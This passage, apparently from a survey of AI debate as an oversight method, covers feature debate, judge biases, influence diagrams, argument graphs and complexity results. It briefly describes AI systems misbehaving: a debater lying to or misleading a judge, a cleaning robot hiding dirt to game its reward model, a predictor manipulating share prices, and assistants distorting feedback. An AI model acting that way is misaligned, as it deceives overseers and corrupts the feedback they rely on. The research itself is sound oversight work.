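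However, the test misses many failures. For example, when the question is whether three bulbs from the bad batch all work, L and H are both 0.01 although the truth is 1, and reversing the order changes neither value. The test also provides no information if the debaters give the same answer. With human judges, the first speaker may have a separate advantage from framing the question, and the two effects could partly cancel.

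### When the evidence is independent

Feature debate works better when each argument has a fixed weight, as when a buyer compares the pros and cons of a car. Formally, once we know whether the car is reliable, learning one feature must tell us nothing more about the others. The weight of a feature is then the logarithm of how much more likely it is if the answer is "yes" than if it is "no", and the weights simply add up:

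final log-odds = prior log-odds + sum of the weights of the revealed features.

With logarithms to base 2, a weight of 1 doubles the odds. Suppose the odds start even, the features in favour of the car have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and those against it have weights of −2 and −1. Each debater reveals its strongest remaining evidence each round, so after two rounds the log-odds are 3 + 2 − 2 − 1 = 2, which gives odds of 4 to 1, or a belief of 80%. The speaking order doesn't affect the result, so L and H are the same and there is only one optimal answer. All the evidence together would give log-odds of 3, or a belief of 89%.

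The remaining error depends on the evidence each side has not yet presented. If the case against the car also included forty minor complaints with a weight of −0.1 each, the full evidence would put the chance that it is reliable at only 33%, but the debate would still end at 80%. If we know how many relevant features there are and the debaters present their strongest evidence first, we can put an upper limit on this error, because no unseen feature can weigh more than the last one its side revealed. For the same reason, the judge can stop early once the losing side can no longer catch up.

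Kovařík and Carey find another favourable case when each feature matters less than the one before. Each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, and the first feature can account for at most half of the possible variation in the answer, the second for at most a quarter, and so on. They prove that after 1 + 2 + … + n rounds the error is at most (n + 2)/2ⁿ⁺¹ of that variation, which is about 19% after 10 rounds (n = 4) and about 0.6% after 55 (n = 10). They leave open which real debates have either structure.

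### Debaters and judges outside the model

Both debaters in the formal model see the entire world. This is unrealistic for the restaurant question, because an AI may not know what the diner likes, but one can extend the model by giving each debater only a partial view. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) studied debates on questions to which nobody has the answer, including moral dilemmas. An AI model chose which side to defend before a judge whose assigned persona probably disagreed with the model's own view. Models argued more persuasively for what they believed. This is encouraging for honesty in a narrow sense, but it favors true answers only if the models' beliefs are accurate.

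Debaters may also play badly. A strong Go player can win from a position that favours a weaker opponent, and a losing player may complicate the game in the hope that the opponent makes a mistake. In a debate, either could allow an inaccurate answer to win.

The assumption that the judge updates perfectly is also an idealisation. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) asked students in Tel Aviv to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals. Their opponent had just shown that it had declined in Bangkok, and they could reply with equally solid evidence from Manila, Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, although its closeness to Bangkok has no bearing on the question. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78% of another group chose Brussels. People apparently expect a listener to give more weight to equally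 solid evidence when it comes from a city near the opponent's example.

A judge may also change its beliefs too little in response to a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate led human judges to the truth despite their prior beliefs, but did not do so for weaker AI models. This is a problem for any plan to replace the human judge with a weaker AI model during training.

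Feature debate also excludes lies. Kovařík and Carey argue that a debater would not benefit from lying about a feature, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check that feature and penalise the liar. One check per debate is enough, provided the opponent knows the feature's true value, the check is reliable and the penalty outweighs what the liar could gain. It is easy to catch an AI this way if it invents a quotation from a document, but harder if it misreports how a sauce tastes.

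Some experiments with language models come close to feature debate, because the debaters quote from a passage that the judge cannot see. In these experiments, debate can beat consultancy, a baseline in which one AI argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. The advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage too, according to the review of earlier work in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). So part of the benefit comes from finding evidence for the judge, which feature debate models well, rather than from helping the judge check an argument.

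The most important restriction may be that debaters can reveal features but cannot make larger claims. In a debate about a photograph, one debater might claim that a brown patch is a dog's ear, and the other that it is the collar of a white cat. They can narrow their disagreement to the colour of one pixel, which the judge can check. Such claims would solve the exclusive-or problem even for 1,024 bulbs. A debater states whether the number of working bulbs is odd or even in each half of the box, and its opponent disputes one half. After ten such steps, they disagree about a single bulb. The bulb examples are therefore weak evidence against debate in general, although similar failures could still occur with questions that do not split up as neatly.

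### A judge who follows rules and a judge who plays

Kovařík and Carey treat the judge as part of the game's rules, not as a player. The judge helps determine which arguments are legal, when the debate ends and each debater's payoff. This leaves open which rule the judge should follow, and updating on the evidence at face value is often not the best one.

Glazer and Rubinstein model a listener who wants to know which of two positions is supported by most of five facts. All 32 combinations count equally, nobody can lie, and there is time to present only two facts. If a single speaker wins by showing any two facts in its favour, it wins wrongly in the ten cases where it has exactly two. A better rule requires two facts from the same group, where facts 1, 2 and 3 form one group and 4 and 5 form the other. A speaker with at least three favourable facts can always do this, but a speaker with exactly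 two can do it in only four of the ten cases. The listener rejects facts 1 and 4, although they are as strong as facts 1 and 2, because a speaker with three favourable facts could have shown two from the same group.

When two debaters each present one fact, the best rule leads to five mistakes if they speak simultaneously and three if they take turns. In this example, having an opponent therefore helps only if the opponent can respond to the other side.

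A judge who is free to choose may still stick to the best rule. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) prove that this can happen in a related model, where a speaker may say anything and the listener can check one fact. Suppose an employer wants to hire only applicants who did well in both of their previous jobs but has time to call just one former boss. The employer picks one at random and hires the applicant if the report is good. If all four combinations of good and bad performance are equally likely and everyone claims to have done well twice, then after a good report there is still a 50% chance that the other job also went well, so the employer has no reason to depart from the rule. However, games like this can have other equilibria that are worse for the listener, so announcing a binding rule may still be useful.

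In AI debate, a judge who departs from the rules may remove the debaters' incentive to be honest. For example, suppose the judge can add only two numbers at a time, and the debaters disagree about the sum of a long list. The rules should make a debater lose if it refuses to split its total into the sums of two halves, because otherwise its opponent has nothing specific to dispute. But once training has made the debater who proposes the total mostly honest, a judge who decides by personal belief will tend to accept the total without asking for the halves, which rewards lying again.

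*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) makes the human a full player, in contrast to what the paper calls the "passive judge" of debate. At every step, an AI agent chooses between acting alone ("play") and deferring ("ask"), and the human simultaneously chooses between "trust" and "oversee". The human can replace the agent's action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Debate is a zero-sum game between two AIs, while the Oversight Game is largely cooperative and gives the human a reason to save attention.

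The main theorem states that if the agent gains by switching from "ask" to "play" in some situation, the human does not lose. It assumes that a single shared quantity, called a potential, rises or falls by exactly as much as a player gains or loses by changing its own strategy. The agent's gain then means the potential has risen, which also benefits the human. The theorem also assumes the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the agent and the human the same reward, but this makes the theorem almost trivial, because whatever benefits one benefits the other.

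In an experiment with simulated tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock, two language models played the agent and the human. After training, the agent asked the human in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones. The training reward relied on the researchers' labels for which situations were risky and how much harm could follow, whereas debate is meant for cases where nobody can supply such labels reliably.

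## Debate as a graph of influences or of arguments

The tree of even a short debate quickly becomes too large to draw, and readers have to follow many branches to work out who knows what. Two kinds of graph are more compact. An influence diagram shows what each debater knows, what it decides and what its reward depends on. An argument graph leaves out the debaters and shows which arguments attack which.

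### Influence diagrams

An influence diagram has three kinds of node. A chance node is something that no player chooses, such as whether a piece of code has a bug. A decision node is a choice made by one player, and a utility node is a player's reward. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the node depends on the quantity the arrow comes from. In a *causal* influence diagram, these arrows stand for cause and effect. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means that the player knows that quantity when it decides. A decision can depend only on quantities linked to it in this way.

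*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws such diagrams for the main proposals for training safe AI. One example is a system that earns a reward for predicting share prices correctly. If people trade on its predictions, the diagram has a path from the prediction through the price to the reward. The system could then bankrupt a company by predicting that its shares will be worthless within a week, and earn the full reward for accuracy. If nobody reads the prediction until the price is known, the path disappears, and the system has no incentive to manipulate the price.

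For a single agent, researchers have proved theorems about which incentives can be read from the graph. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, use the graph alone to work out which nodes an agent has an incentive to observe or to influence. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give criteria that are sound and complete for some types of incentive. Sound means that if the criterion rules an incentive out, no choice of probabilities and rewards can produce it. Complete means that if the criterion does not rule an incentive out, at least one such choice produces it, though others may not.

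The debate diagram has four kinds of node:

- Q, a chance node, is the user's question.
- The decision nodes are the debaters' statements. Each debater knows the question and the earlier statements it is replying to.
- J is the user's judgement. A person produces it, but the diagram treats it as a chance node, so the judge has no aims of its own.
- R¹ and R², the utility nodes, are the two debaters' rewards, which depend on J.

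The graph has no node for the right answer. Every path from a statement to a reward goes through J, so each debater has an incentive to influence the judgement, whether with true statements or false ones. To show why a debater might gain by being honest, the graph would need a node for the facts, with information links to the debaters and an arrow to J for anything the judge can check, such as the version number in the code debate. Without that arrow, the facts can affect the judgement only through what the debaters choose to say.

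An influence diagram also predicts behaviour only if the agents pursue the rewards shown in it. A debater with a latent objective, such as disclosing a hidden fact, would need a second utility node, but the person drawing the diagram may not know to add it.

### Reward modelling and amplification beside debate

In the diagram for reward modelling, an agent acts in an environment over many steps. At each step, a data-generating process, G, produces feedback based on what has happened so far and the user's hidden preferences. A reward model trained on the earlier feedback then scores the current state. The preferences affect the reward only through the feedback.

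An action can therefore raise later rewards either by improving the state, which is what the user wants, or by changing the feedback and so the reward model. A cleaning robot that hides dirt from the person rating it may teach the reward model to give hidden dirt a high score. Debate has a similar weakness, because a debater can gain by misleading the judge. But the debate diagram has a second agent who gains when the first loses and whose statements also affect J. The reward modelling diagram has no such agent, so nobody in it has an incentive to point out the dirt.

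In the diagram for amplification, the user combines an older system's answers to sub-questions into an estimate Â. A new system then trains with Â in place of the correct answer. The new system's answer does not affect Â, so it can raise its reward only by predicting Â better, not by persuading the user. This is an advantage over debate, but only if the user settles on Â before reading the new system's answer. Otherwise, the path from the share-price example would return. The older system's answers do affect Â, so the new system will learn any mistakes in them, and no node in the diagram represents a check for those mistakes.

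Both proposals are meant to be repeated, but the diagrams barely show this. Everitt and colleagues include the earlier agents of recursive reward modelling in G, so the diagram is the same whether the feedback comes from an unaided person or from a person advised by ten generations of AI assistants. They considered drawing the earlier agents as players, but found that this complicated the diagram without adding much insight, and they call the matter an implementation detail. It seems more important than that for oversight, because assistants with aims of their own have an incentive to distort the feedback, and the diagram cannot show this incentive if the assistants are part of G.

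### From a diagram to a game tree

Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, showed how to convert a diagram with several players into a game tree. Take a debate with one statement each. The code is either correct or faulty. The proposer knows which and claims one or the other. The critic hears the claim, but has not seen the code, and accepts or disputes it. The judgement depends on all three. The conversion has four steps:

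1. List every decision, and every quantity that some player observes before deciding, in an order that respects the arrows. Here the list is code, claim, reply. The judgement is left out because nobody acts on it.
2. Draw a tree that branches on each item in turn. Two options at each of three levels give eight end points.
3. Group the points that a player cannot tell apart. The critic moves at four points in the tree but knows only the claim, so these form two groups, called information sets.
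4. Calculate the probabilities of the chance branches from the diagram, and the payoff at each end point by averaging over anything left out, here the judgement.

Koller and Milch prove that any set of strategies gives the same payoffs in the tree as in the diagram, so an equilibrium of one is an equilibrium of the other. The diagram makes some facts easier to see. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) compares the two forms for a hiring algorithm whose input includes whether an applicant went to university but not whether the applicant is hard-working. The tree has four decision points for the algorithm, grouped by dotted lines. The diagram has one decision node, and the missing arrow from "hard-working" shows that the algorithm lacks that information.

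The tree can also be exponentially larger than the diagram. Koller and Milch give the example of landowners along a new road, each of whom sees only their own land and the two plots immediately to the north before building. The diagram grows in proportion to the number of owners, while the tree at least doubles with each one. Debate benefits less from the compact diagram, because debaters usually read the whole transcript. With twenty yes-or-no statements, the diagram needs only twenty decision nodes, but the last speaker's strategy must still include a reply to each of 524,288 possible transcripts.

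A more useful idea for debate is strategic relevance. One decision relies on another if a player needs to know how the other player will choose, or has chosen, in order to make the best choice. In the one-round debate, the critic has only the claim to go on, so it must know how often this proposer lies. Now add an information link from the code to the critic. The critic can then work out its best reply from the code and the claim, whatever the proposer's habits are. This is the difference between the critic who watched a hundred boxes being packed and the critic with a bulb tester, and here one can read it off the graph. (In a longer debate it is true only of the last move, because the best early move depends on how the opponent will respond.)

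But adding the new link means assuming that the critic knows whether the code is faulty. The diagram is the same whether finding the bug takes a minute or a thousand years. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of analysis does not prominently feature concerns about bounded rationality, the limits on what an agent can work out. An influence diagram can therefore show that a critic would gain by reporting a flaw, but not that the critic has the time or computing power to find one.

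### Which argument attacks which

Argument graphs come from research on how to reason with conflicting information. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) defines an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. The arguments have no internal structure, so only what an argument attacks and what attacks it matter.

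In the code debate, for example, the proposal is that the code change is correct. The critique that one function returns a wrong value attacks the proposal. The rebuttal that the library's documentation shows the value to be right attacks the critique.

A set of arguments *defends* an argument if it attacks each of that argument's attackers. To compute the grounded set, start with the empty set and repeatedly replace it with all the arguments that the current set defends, until nothing changes. The empty set defends only arguments that have no attackers:

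1. Nothing attacks the rebuttal, so it enters.
2. The proposal's only attacker is the critique, which the rebuttal attacks, so the proposal enters.
3. The critique stays out, because nothing in the set attacks the rebuttal. The grounded set is {rebuttal, proposal}.

Suppose the critic then objects that the production system runs a different version of the library from the one documented. This objection attacks the rebuttal, and nothing attacks the objection, so it enters the accepted set first. It defends the critique, which enters next. The proposal is now out of the set, because only the rebuttal defended it. If the judge checks the version number and finds that the two versions are the same, this fact attacks the objection, and the rebuttal and the proposal return to the set.

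When arguments attack each other in a cycle, the grounded set may be empty. In a standard example, one argument is that Richard Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and the other is that he was not a pacifist, because he was a Republican. Each attacks the other, so neither is free of attackers and nothing enters the set at the first step. The grounded set is also empty when three arguments attack each other in a ring. Dung also defines a more permissive standard, the preferred extension, which is a largest possible set that contains no internal attacks and defends all its members. The Nixon graph has two preferred extensions, each containing one of the arguments.

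An argument outside a cycle can break it. Dung imagines an exchange between people from two warring countries. The first says that talks are impossible because the second speaker's government does not recognise the first's. The second replies that the first speaker's government does not recognise theirs either, and these two arguments attack each other. The first speaker then adds that the second speaker's government is a terrorist government, which would justify not recognising it. Nothing attacks this new argument, so it enters the grounded set. Because it defeats the second speaker's reply, the first speaker's original argument enters the set too.

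An empty grounded set means the judge has no decision. If the judge treats an undecided proposal as rejected, a critic can block a true claim by finding an argument that attacks the rebuttal and is attacked only by it. The protocol then loses completeness but not soundness. *Rashomon Memory* (2026) describes a system in which several AI perspectives attack one another's proposals about what an agent should remember. When the grounded set is empty, the system treats this as a separate outcome, called surfacing, and does not pick a winner.

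### The same computation as a game

Two players can also find out whether an argument belongs to the grounded set by arguing about it. Caminada's *A Discussion Protocol for Grounded Semantics (proofs)* describes such a game between a proponent and an opponent, who correspond to the proposer and the critic. The proponent asserts that an argument has to be the case. The opponent answers with an attacker that it says can be the case, and the proponent must then attack that argument. When an argument has no remaining attackers, the opponent must concede it and retract any argument that the conceded one attacks.

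In the three-argument debate, the proponent asserts the proposal, the opponent raises the critique and the proponent asserts the rebuttal. Nothing attacks the rebuttal, so the opponent concedes it, retracts the critique and concedes the proposal. In the Nixon example, the proponent asserts that Nixon was a pacifist, and the opponent raises Nixon's party as a counterargument. The proponent's only reply is to assert again that Nixon was a pacifist. The game ends once an argument has come up twice. The proponent has the burden of proof and therefore loses, because the opponent has not conceded the main argument.

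Caminada proves that the proponent has a winning strategy for an argument exactly when that argument is in the grounded set. The game takes a number of moves proportional to the number of arguments whose status it has to settle, whereas an older game for the same purpose could take exponentially many.

This theorem establishes soundness and completeness for membership of the grounded set, not for truth. The charge of terrorism in Dung's example is accepted because nobody answered it. Similarly, a rebuttal that misquotes the documentation enters the grounded set if the critic does not check the quotation. Somebody also has to decide what counts as an attack. In *ABDA-NL* (2026), a tool for exploring arguments in ordinary language, a direct contradiction succeeds only if the attacking argument is at least as strong as the part it contradicts, so the framework needs a ranking of strengths before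 it can compute anything.

Caminada's players also choose from a fixed list of arguments, while AI debaters have to find theirs. Buhl and colleagues describe obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can feasibly identify. An attack that would defeat such an argument exists in principle, but neither debater can add it to the graph, so the false argument is accepted.

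### An argument graph built by language models

Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, tested whether computing a verdict from an argument graph is better than asking a language model directly. They used 2,186 cases from six collections of debates and discussions, including US Supreme Court cases, Oxford-style public debates and Wikipedia discussions about deleting articles. The task in each case was to judge whether a claim about the outcome, such as that the side in favour won, was true.

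The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash read the transcript and played each speaker in turn. As each speaker, it wrote an argument for or against the claim, and then one argument supporting and one attacking something in that first layer. It also scored how valid each argument was and how strongly it bore on its target. A second model, which outputs probabilities instead of text, gave the claim a starting strength.

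Han and colleagues use a graded rule for this instead of the grounded set, and it allows support as well as attack. The strength of each attacker and supporter is first multiplied by the weight of its link, which is 1 in the example below. For each argument, the rule then multiplies together (1 − strength) for all its attackers, does the same for its supporters, and subtracts the second product from the first. If the result is 0.2, the argument's strength moves 20% of the way towards 1, and if it is −0.2, 20% of the way towards 0. For example, a claim that starts at 0.5, with a supporter of strength 0.8 and an attacker of strength 0.6, has a result of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and rises to 0.6. If a rebuttal of strength 0.5 attacks the attacker, the attacker falls to 0.3 and the claim rises to 0.75. The prediction is "true" if the claim ends at 0.5 or above.

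| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Graph, with the verdict computed by the rule | 78.41% |
| The probability model alone | 76.99% |
| Majority of five answers from the language model | 76.44% |
| The language model shown the graph and asked for a verdict | 75.07% |
| Graph, with every claim starting at 0.5 | 74.75% |
| The language model alone | 74.38% |
| ArgLLM, an earlier argument-graph method | 64.64% |

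The rule used the graph better than the language model did, which is some support for fixed rules of judgement. But most of the gain over the language model alone came from the probability model. The graph added 1.42 percentage points to the probability model's accuracy, or about 31 cases. It helped most where that model's confidence was low. Where confidence was at least 80%, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

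In a debate on allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport, the probability model gave the side in favour a 38.5% chance of winning. The graph raised this to 52.6%, which correctly made that side the winner. Without the links from two rebuttals, the figure would have been 49.2% and the verdict would have been wrong.

In a separate test, Han and colleagues applied the grounded set to conflicting evidence from web searches, with the more credible source attacking the less credible one. With ten pieces of evidence per question, the grounded set contained all ten in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the collection. In those cases it did not separate good evidence from bad. On the collection with the most conflict, telling the language model which evidence was in the grounded set lowered its accuracy from 78.23% to 76.72%. Also giving the model the credibility scores raised its accuracy to 80.33%.

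For overseeing AI, the main limitation of the debate results is that the graph was used to predict which side people would favour. The right answer in the public debates was the side that gained more support from the audience, and in the Supreme Court cases it was the side the court ruled for. A method could predict these outcomes very well while marking false claims as correct because people find them convincing.

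## How much a limited judge can decide

In the last section's court cases and public debates, an answer was right only because a court or an audience had chosen it. Complexity theorists study questions whose answers are fixed in advance, and ask which of them a weak judge can get right by watching a debate. Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect debaters, a polynomial-time judge can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

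### Moves as quantifiers

In the formal model, the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm H that outputs 1 when it rules for the proposer. Without a debate, H's only input is the question q. If the proposer may make one statement x, it can win exactly when some x makes H output 1, written ∃x. If the critic may then reply with y, the proposer needs an x that makes H output 1 for every y, written ∃x ∀y. Each further move adds a quantifier.

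| Number of moves | The proposer can win exactly when | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) = 1 | P |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P |
| A fixed number n | ∃x ∀y ∃z … H(q, x, y, z, …) = 1 | ΣₙP |
| Grows polynomially with the length of q | The same, with more quantifiers for longer questions | PSPACE |

(The Σ classes are a ladder of problems between NP and PSPACE.)

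Here is a debate with three moves. The proposer claims that there is an x such that for every y there is a z that makes this formula true:

(x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z)

The last two brackets are both true only if z is the opposite of y. The proposer sets x to true, the critic chooses y, and the proposer wins by setting z to the opposite of y. If the proposer had set x to false, the critic could have won by setting y to false, which makes the first bracket false. The order of moves also matters, because if the proposer had to choose z before seeing y, the critic could win by setting y to the same value as z.

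### One path through the tree

This game has eight possible endings, and the formula is true in three of them. The judge checks only one ending, by putting the three chosen values into the formula. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ possible endings, and the judge still checks only one.

One ending is enough because perfect players reach an ending with the same value as the whole tree. If the claim is true, the proposer always has a move that keeps a win possible, and if it is false, the critic does. When the players are careless, the ending is poor evidence of whether the claim is true. For example, the claim that some x equals every y is false, but a critic who mistakenly chooses y equal to x will lose the debate.

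Irving and colleagues do not let debaters change their argument, so that the debate stays on one path. In their example, one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other Bali. The first can object that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. But if the first debater suggests Hawaii instead, it should lose, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. The rule would be odd in a conversation between people, who often change their minds when they learn something.

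### The proof in both directions

To show that debate covers all of PSPACE, we have to turn any computation with limited memory into a debate. Suppose a program uses 100 bits of memory and always behaves the same way on the same input. It has at most 2¹⁰⁰ memory states and would loop forever if it repeated one, so if it stops at all, it stops within 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The debate goes like this:

1. The proposer claims that the program ends with "yes" and writes down the contents of its memory halfway through.
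2. The critic picks the half of the run that it disputes.
3. The proposer writes down the memory contents halfway through that half, and the critic picks again.
4. After 100 rounds, a single step is left. The judge runs the program for that one step and compares the result.

An honest proposer reports only states that the program reaches, so it can defend either half. If the original claim is false, at least one half is also false, and the critic can pick a false half each time. In a logical formula, the proposer's choice of a midpoint corresponds to "there is" and the critic's choice of a half to "for every". The debate takes about 10,000 bits, even if the program runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

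Irving and colleagues use the same halving to count prime numbers. There are 172 primes below 1,024, and 97 of them are below 512. A proposer who claims 173 has to give a wrong count for at least one of the halves. After ten halvings, the debaters disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

No debate of polynomial length can decide a problem outside PSPACE. An algorithm can work out who wins such a debate as it would for a board game with a limited number of moves, by trying every line of play and reusing the same memory for each.

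Some questions need more rounds than the judge has time for. Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater could then win by arguing that the question is too hard to settle. Suppose a debate about who wins a board game can last at most 100 moves. One debater says that the game will take longer than that, so the two play it out while the other debater tries to win quickly. If the game is still going after 100 moves, the debater who admitted ignorance was right. The judge has to reward admissions of ignorance sparingly, because a debater who can always win with one has no reason to answer the question.

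### The handwritten-digit experiment

Irving and colleagues' 2018 experiment used images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. The debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, which had learned to recognise digits from a few pixels chosen at random from the pen strokes.

The debaters chose their moves by searching ahead, without any training. Each one simulated 10,000 continuations per move and could consult the actual judge during the search, which brought its play fairly close to perfect.

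| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest debater wins, liar can switch digits | Honest debater wins, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

When the liar could switch digits, the judge chose among all ten digits, as it did with random pixels, so those two columns are comparable. Debate added 11.5 percentage points with four pixels and 15 with six. The last column is harder to compare because the judge chose between only two digits, while the liar could try all nine false digits and needed only one to succeed.

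The honest debater won more often when it moved second. With four pixels and no commitment, it won 68.4% of games when it moved second and 51.0% when it moved first. With commitment, it won 86.7% and 83.8%.

The most successful lies were that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because debaters could not show black pixels. Otherwise, an honest debater could have proved that a digit was not an 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 would have a line.

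The debaters could not lie about a pixel, and the judge did not have to follow an argument. The experiment therefore supports the narrow claim that evidence chosen by two opponents can be more useful to a weak judge than the same amount of evidence chosen at random.

### How many bits the judge has to read

A polynomial-time judge may still have far too much to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function as the smallest total number of bits a judge must read from the input and the transcript to reach the right verdict whenever the honest side plays well. The judge can choose each bit based on those already read, and the transcript can be any length.

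If the answer can depend on any of n input bits, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. It must be able to reach every input bit, but each bit it reads can direct it to only one of two places, so a judge that reads 10 bits can reach only about a thousand different input bits. For a million input bits, it needs at least 20 reads.

The upper limit of log₂ N + 3 bits for a circuit of N gates comes from the following protocol. The proposer writes down the output of every gate. The critic then gives the address of a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs, or of the final gate if its output contradicts the proposer's claim. The judge reads the address, which takes log₂ N bits, and then the gate's output and its two inputs, which take three more. The critic can always find such a gate when the proposer's claim is false, because if every output followed from its gate's inputs, the final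 output would be correct and would contradict the claim.

For example, a circuit of 1,048,575 exclusive-or gates can compute whether a list of 1,048,576 bits contains an odd number of ones. A judge can decide a debate about the answer by reading 23 bits, and no debate protocol would work with fewer than 20.

Another protocol suits shallow circuits. If the proposer claims that the output is 0, the debaters start at the final gate and work down. At an "and" gate, the proposer names an input that it says is 0, and at an "or" gate, the critic names one that it says is 1. When they reach an input bit, the judge checks it. This debate is the formula game in another form. The judge reads one bit per layer plus the input bit, so a circuit with a million gates in 1,000 layers requires 1,001 bits, compared with 23 for the protocol with gate addresses.

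The paper's main theorem applies the address protocol to the judge itself. Any problem in PSPACE can be decided by a long debate with a polynomial-time judge. After that debate, the proposer writes out the judge's computation gate by gate, the critic points to one gate, and the real judge checks only that gate. If the original judge's computation took a billion gates, the new judge reads 33 bits.

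Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the functions a judge can decide by reading at most a constant times log₂ n bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a polynomial-length hint that depends only on the length of the input. To show that such a judge can decide nothing outside PSPACE/poly, they note that there are only polynomially many places the judge could look. The debaters can skip any round the judge would never look at, and a table of the judge's behaviour is short enough to serve as the hint.

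The paper's conclusion that a judge needs only around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem, is too optimistic. If the original judge's computation takes n³ gates, the theorem gives about 63 bits, and it gives more for more complex judges. Bits are also an odd measure of human effort, because to make use of 23 bits, a person has to know what the gate at that address is supposed to do.

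Letting the judge toss coins hardly reduces how much it must read, since a randomised judge that errs at most a third of the time still has to read about log₂ n − 3 bits. This is consistent with the 1995 result about a voter who needs only a fixed number of bits from a debate, because that voter already knows the whole question and the result counts only the bits read from the debate.

One can also limit the judge's memory. *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) studies a judge whose memory and number of coin tosses do not grow with the input. For any problem in P, the debaters can play a game that moves a few pointers along the input. The proposer reports which symbol each pointer is on. The judge can follow only one pointer, so it secretly picks one at random and rules against the proposer if the proposer misreports that pointer's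 symbol. If the proposer lies about another pointer, the critic can concede the round, and the judge picks again in the next one.

An honest proposer always wins. With four pointers, Gezer's formula gives 35 rounds and 70 coin tosses to keep the error below 1%. The judge must still read the debate as it unfolds, so this saves memory but not reading time.

### Expensive debates and large circuits

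A function computed by a circuit with N gates has a debate in which the judge reads at most log₂ N + 3 bits. Proving that the judge must read many bits therefore also proves that the function needs a large circuit. For example, if the judge must read at least log₂ n + 6 bits to decide a problem in NP on inputs of length n, then any circuit for that problem must have at least 8n gates.

Such a result would have been a breakthrough in February 2026, when the paper appeared. According to *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026), the best lower bounds then known for an explicit function were about 5n gates for circuits built from "and", "or" and "not", and 3.1n if any two-input gate is allowed. A counting argument shows that most functions need exponentially many gates, but it is very hard to prove this for any particular function. In April, *Constructive Separations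 from Gate Elimination* (2026) still described it as an open problem to find an explicit function in NP that needs more than linearly many gates.

That problem has since been solved. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI posted a proof of a more-than-linear lower bound for tensor networks (small tables of numbers joined by shared indices) that test whether all the entries in a list are different. Zhou (2026), in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, credits Weis with the corresponding result for ordinary circuits of two-input gates and derives it another way. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) includes a Lean proof of the step from these networks to circuits.

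So a lower bound of 8n gates is no longer out of reach, and the difficulty of proving circuit lower bounds is now a weaker reason to expect that debate lower bounds will be hard to prove. But the new result does not establish how many bits any debate needs, because a function can need a very large circuit and still have a debate in which the judge reads few bits, as the hardest problems in PSPACE probably do. It also leaves open whether some function in P needs log₂ n + 6 bits.

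### When the judge is a black box

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open what happens when the judge is an opaque system, such as a large language model, or when the question depends on human values. The 33-bit protocol requires the proposer to write out the judge's computation gate by gate, which nobody can do for a human judge.

A theorem *relativises* if it remains true when every player, including the judge, can query the same oracle. This test is useful for oversight because a proof about human judgement can use people's answers but not their inner workings.

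IP = PSPACE, which Shamir proved in 1992, fails this test. It states that a polynomial-time judge who can toss coins can check any claim in PSPACE by questioning a single untrusted prover. The proof turns logic into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

- "x and y" becomes xy.
- "not x" becomes 1 − x.
- "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y).

The judge can also evaluate these expressions at numbers other than 0 and 1. For example, if x is 2 and y is 3, "x or y" becomes −1. Such values have no logical meaning, but they help the judge catch lies. Two different polynomials of degree 3 in one variable agree at no more than three points, so if the prover misstates such a polynomial, checking it at one point chosen at random from a billion will almost certainly expose the lie.

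The judge can do this check because it has the formula and can put any numbers into it. The check would fail if part of the formula were a person's judgement of whether a contract clause protects the client. A computer stores the clause as a string of zeros and ones, and a person can read the text and answer. But a string containing a 2 does not correspond to any text, so the person has nothing to read.

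Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out in the doubly-efficient debate paper that IP = PSPACE is false when the computation can consult a black box. For example, suppose a single prover claims that a customer-service policy gives an acceptable result for each of 2¹⁰⁰ possible complaints. The judge can ask a person about only a few of them, and would almost certainly miss one bad case. A critic could name the bad case, and the judge would then need to ask only about that one.

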